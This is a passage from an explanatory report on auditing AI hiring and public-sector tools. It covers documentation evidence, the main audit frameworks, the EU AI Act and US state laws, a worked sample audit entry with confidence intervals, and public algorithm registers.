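An auditor checking a model card needs the version of the model it describes, and a label like "version 3" is weak evidence of a match. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes a digital signature covering the whole package of files and a history of every version's training settings. The signature relies on a hash, a short code calculated from the files, which changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who records the hash of the tested version can later confirm that an employer is using the same one. But an auditor can't calculate a hash for a language model that runs on another company's servers, and none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders another way to confirm which model they were using.

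Logs are harder to write selectively because the software creates them as it runs. They might show that someone lowered the cut-off from 70 to 65 in March, or that recruiters overruled only three of 2,000 recommendations. An auditor can also check other records against them. For example, logs of rejection emails going out two seconds after each score would disprove a model card's claim that a person reviews every rejection.

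An impact assessment is mostly a forecast of a system's effects, which can only be checked once the system is in use. Before release, the auditor can test the promised safeguards and ask the people the developer claims to have consulted whether anyone consulted them. EU data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The developer can keep all these records together in a design history file.

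### What the main frameworks demand

A buyer needs to know whether a framework applies to an organisation or a product. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, applies to an organisation. AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, applies to a product and combines software that tests a model with a checklist about how people built and manage it.

Four others offer guidance but have no certificate of their own. The US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry out an impact assessment, and IEEE 7003 (2025) deals with bias in algorithms. Galdon Clavell wrote her checklist for the European Data Protection Board.

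| Framework | Covers | On stability | On fairness | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Procedures for testing systems and monitoring them in use | Procedures for assessing effects on people and groups | Policies, assessments and internal audits, plus a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One system's effects | Foreseeable failures and misuse | Benefits and harms for individuals and groups | An impact assessment |
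| NIST framework | An organisation and its systems | Evidence that a system is valid and reliable, with the limits of that evidence | An evaluation of fairness and bias | Documented results |
| IEEE 7003 | Bias in one system | Checks for drift that could create new bias | Affected groups, their place in the data, and tests | A "bias profile" kept throughout the system's life |
| AI Verify | A product | Software tests of robustness, and questions about reproducibility | Software tests that compare groups | A report combining test results and answers |
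| Galdon Clavell's checklist | One system in its setting | Version history and training settings | Protected groups and each group's results | A model card, a map of the system and an audit report |

None of the six documents sets a maximum error rate or an acceptable gap between groups. A company could set its own limit at 5%, find that changing the file format alters 3.4% of the CV tool's decisions, record the result and keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier might think 5% too lenient, but the standard provides no figure to enforce.

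A certificate for procedures still has some value, because a product test covers only one version at one time, and a company that retests after every update is more likely to notice when something goes wrong. But the buyer should check the certificate's scope, which may leave out the department that makes the CV tool.

Developers usually run AI Verify on their own computers, so they don't have to show anyone the model or the data. This also means outsiders can't see how the developer chose the test cases. Singapore's government doesn't use the tool to set ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. The original software works on models that classify or predict from tables and images. The foundation that maintains AI Verify has a separate toolkit, Moonshot, for testing language models.

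NIST's framework is useful because it recommends that organisations document how far their results apply beyond the test conditions. It also distinguishes between bias in society's institutions, in data and calculations, and in human judgement, such as a recruiter's habit of trusting the score. The framework is voluntary, and its text may change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so a company that cites the framework should name the version.

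Galdon Clavell gives the clearest instructions for handling missing documents. The auditor goes through a list that includes impact assessments, data-sharing agreements and ethics approvals, notes whether each is available, and records a justification for any that are missing. She also asks whether the organisation keeps a sample of its training data for future audits. Her checklist dates from January 2023, before the AI Act passed, and her views are not necessarily the board's.

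### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will turn many of these voluntary records into legal duties for developers ("providers") of high-risk systems. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise providers.

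Systems already on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The CV tool's developer could therefore start selling it in November 2027 and continue for years without a conformity assessment. Replacing the language model inside it would probably count as a significant change, but the developer might dispute that, especially if the supplier replaced the model without notice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

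Articles 10 to 15 contain the main technical requirements:

| Article | What it covers | What the CV tool's provider would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data | Training and test data that represent the applicants, and a search for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file that shows how the tool meets the requirements |
| 12 | Logs | Automatic records of events while the tool is in use |
| 13 | Instructions for deployers | The tool's purpose, accuracy and limits, including how it performs for particular groups where appropriate |
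| 14 | Human oversight | A way for recruiters to understand, overrule and stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Suitable levels of all three, maintained over time |

**Data.** Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* by Davenport (2025), who leads one of the groups writing the European standards. The Act doesn't define "sufficiently". If people over 55 make up 15% of an employer's applicants but 2% of the training data, the provider has to argue that 2% is enough or find more data.

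The 2026 amendments also widened the exception for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. The exception now covers deployers and other AI systems, with the same safeguards, and using it is optional. The European Union kept the ban on giving other parties access to the data. An outside auditor can instead write the analysis code and have the provider run it, but then has to trust that the provider used the right data.

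**Stability.** *Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these rules.

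A system can have consistent accuracy, which is a form of performance stability, without having output stability. Suppose the CV tool makes the wrong decision on 100 of 1,000 CVs, and on a second run it gets a different 100 wrong. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but 200 applicants got different decisions. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which an auditor could reasonably read as covering this case. A provider could reply that "as possible" makes the requirement a loose one. Until a standard or a court settles the question, the auditor should test both kinds of stability and report them separately.

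Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A developer that retrains the child-abuse tool on past investigations could argue that the rule doesn't apply, because the tool didn't learn while in use.

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and these include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. The CV tool's provider has to decide what to log, and an auditor would want at least the version, cut-off, score and final decision for each applicant.

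*Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a rejected applicant complains after a year, the provider might therefore still have its description of how the tool should work but no record of what it did in her case. An employer can prevent this with a contract that requires the provider to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

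### The technical file, the declaration and the missing standards

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical file. Much of it resembles a datasheet and a model card, and the annex explicitly calls for datasheets. The provider must describe the system's purpose, versions, design choices and trade-offs, training data, human oversight and monitoring plan. It must also explain why its performance measures suit the system.

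For an audit of stability and fairness, the most useful parts are the accuracy for specific groups and the evidence from tests. The annex requires measures of robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, test logs, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because it requires all the reports, an auditor can treat a file with only the favourable results as incomplete. The auditor can also use the signatures to identify people to interview.

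Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may fill in a simplified form that the Commission has to design. This is sensible for a firm with eight employees, but a small firm's CV tool can reject as many people as a large firm's. The form's length will matter less than whether companies still have to report results by group.

The file is not public. Regulators can demand it, and so can a notified body assessing the system. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can get documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. A rejected applicant can't get them, and an employer is entitled only to the instructions for use unless its contract gives it more.

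If the developer relies on another company's language model, the Act requires a written agreement between them on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

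After the conformity assessment, which most providers carry out themselves, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes sole responsibility for it. This short document identifies the system and its provider, states that the system meets the Act's requirements, and lists the standards used. It contains no test results, so an employer who receives only the declaration cannot tell how often the CV tool misses good applicants.

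The standards matter because the Act's own wording is general. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has officially listed under the Act, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 lawmakers still cited delayed standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a provider the same presumption. Without a harmonised standard, the provider must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical file, and an auditor must judge each one separately.

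### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm (*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The privacy group EPIC objects that legislators removed many important safety and testing requirements (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

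The remaining duties mostly concern documentation. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its decisions. It must also notify them of important updates. The required disclosures don't include test results. A developer that has never tested its CV tool for bias may have no known bias to disclose, so the law could discourage testing.

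Rejected applicants have more rights than they do in New York. Within 30 days, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to request the tool's name and version. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. An auditor could use these requirements for the reviewer as a criterion for any appeal process.

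Colorado's law also covers more tools than New York's. It applies if a tool's output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. An employer that gives a CV score the same weight as a work test and a reference can avoid New York's law, but would probably fall under Colorado's. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027.

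One of California's two sets of rules is its privacy regulations. From 1 January 2027, these cover businesses that let a tool replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as hiring. The businesses must tell people about the tool in advance, answer requests for information about how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses a hiring tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A validity test and a bias audit would be the obvious evidence for the last two conditions.

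The state's rules on employment discrimination have covered automated tools since October 2025 and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. They apply even when a person makes the final decision. An employer whose recruiters carefully review every score might therefore fall outside the privacy rules but still need its records to answer a discrimination claim.

### A sample audit entry

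None of these laws prescribes a format for a single finding. The following two entries for the CV tool show what a reader needs in order to check the auditor's reasoning:

| | Stability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | Applicants can use any common file format | The tool treats well-qualified men and women alike |
| System | Version 4.2, cut-off 70, hash on file | The same |
| Criterion, fixed before the test | The decision differs between PDF and plain text for at most 1% of CVs | Rejection rates differ by at most 3 percentage points, and the whole 95% interval is within that limit |
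| Test | 1,000 CVs, each in both formats | 2,000 well-qualified applicants of each sex |
| Result | 34 decisions changed, or 3.4% | The tool rejected 220 women (11%) and 180 men (9%), a gap of 2 points |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 2.4% to 4.7%. Resubmitting the same PDFs changed only four decisions | 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.9 points |
| Verdict | Fail | Inconclusive |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody tested Word files or scans | Two recruiters decided who was well qualified and may share a bias |
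| Next step | The developer repairs the PDF reader and the auditor repeats the test | The auditor tests a larger, fresh sample |

The developer might prefer to report the second result as a pass, since 2 is less than 3. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.11 × 0.89/2,000 + 0.09 × 0.91/2,000) ≈ 0.0095,

and 1.96 times this is about 1.9 points, so the true gap could well be above the limit. If the rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 7,000 applicants of each sex to bring the top of the interval down to 3 points. The sample should be fresh and its size fixed in advance. If the developer can keep adding applicants and stop as soon as the tool passes, it gets many chances to be lucky.

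A developer has more reason to leave the row for remaining doubt blank than any other, and the next auditor should begin with that row.

### Public registers

A public register lets people find out about a system without asking its owner. The AI Act creates one for the EU, and providers must enter most high-risk systems in it before selling them. The public part of an entry includes the system's purpose, the declaration of conformity and usually the instructions for use, so a job applicant could look up the CV tool's declared accuracy. But among deployers, only public authorities and those acting for them have to register, so the applicant couldn't use the register to find out which private employers use the tool.

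Some providers will decide that their systems are not high-risk, even though the systems are used in a listed area such as hiring. These providers still have to register, but since the 2026 amendments the entry no longer includes a short summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. They have to keep the full assessment, and regulators can ask for it. This is better than New York's system because the public can see who has claimed the exemption and on which legal condition. In New York, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply leaves no public record of that decision.

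The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has a partly outdated entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check. The page correctly marks the system as out of use and gives September 2023 as the end date. Someone last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after the city cancelled the project, but it still contains the favourable claims about fairness and accuracy that the city made before the pilot. It also describes the evaluation of the pilot as still to come and doesn't give the outcome, so a resident who read only this page wouldn't learn why the city dropped the tool.

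A register should date each claim separately and link it to the test that supports it. When a system is withdrawn, its owner should have to add the reason to the register.

### How complete the documents are

Documentation of the largest AI models also has gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, because the company didn't consider it a frontier model. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project that scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100. The average in 2024 was 58, but the researchers changed the questions and the set of companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. IBM scored 95, which suggests that the others could disclose much more.

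Agents have even less documentation. The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, its researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

These projects mostly check whether information exists, which is much easier than checking whether it is true, so a complete document can still be worthless. For example, the New York bias audit with randomly generated scores would have had a table of impact ratios much like any other audit's.

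### Does paperwork replace scrutiny?

Critics of compliance documents argue that companies learn to fill in forms instead of fixing their products, and Amsterdam's Smart Check gives them some support. According to its register entry, the city used a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security scan, an ethical guide and a framework from the national audit office, but problems still occurred in the live pilot.

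But journalists could also use the city's records to find out what went wrong, by comparing the model, its training data and its test results with what the city had promised. Rhea and colleagues had no such records for Humantic AI and had to work out by experiment how it produced its scores.

The best evidence on this objection comes from New York, where the State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies as the city's enforcement agency and found far more possible violations. Much of the difference came from how carefully each office read the documents, though better documents might also have helped.

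Auditors can make false claims risky for developers by testing a random sample. Suppose a technical file contains 200 testable claims, ten of them false. If the auditor tests 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 66%. With 40, it is about 90%. This works only if the auditor sees the original evidence and chooses the sample, since a developer could choose only true claims.
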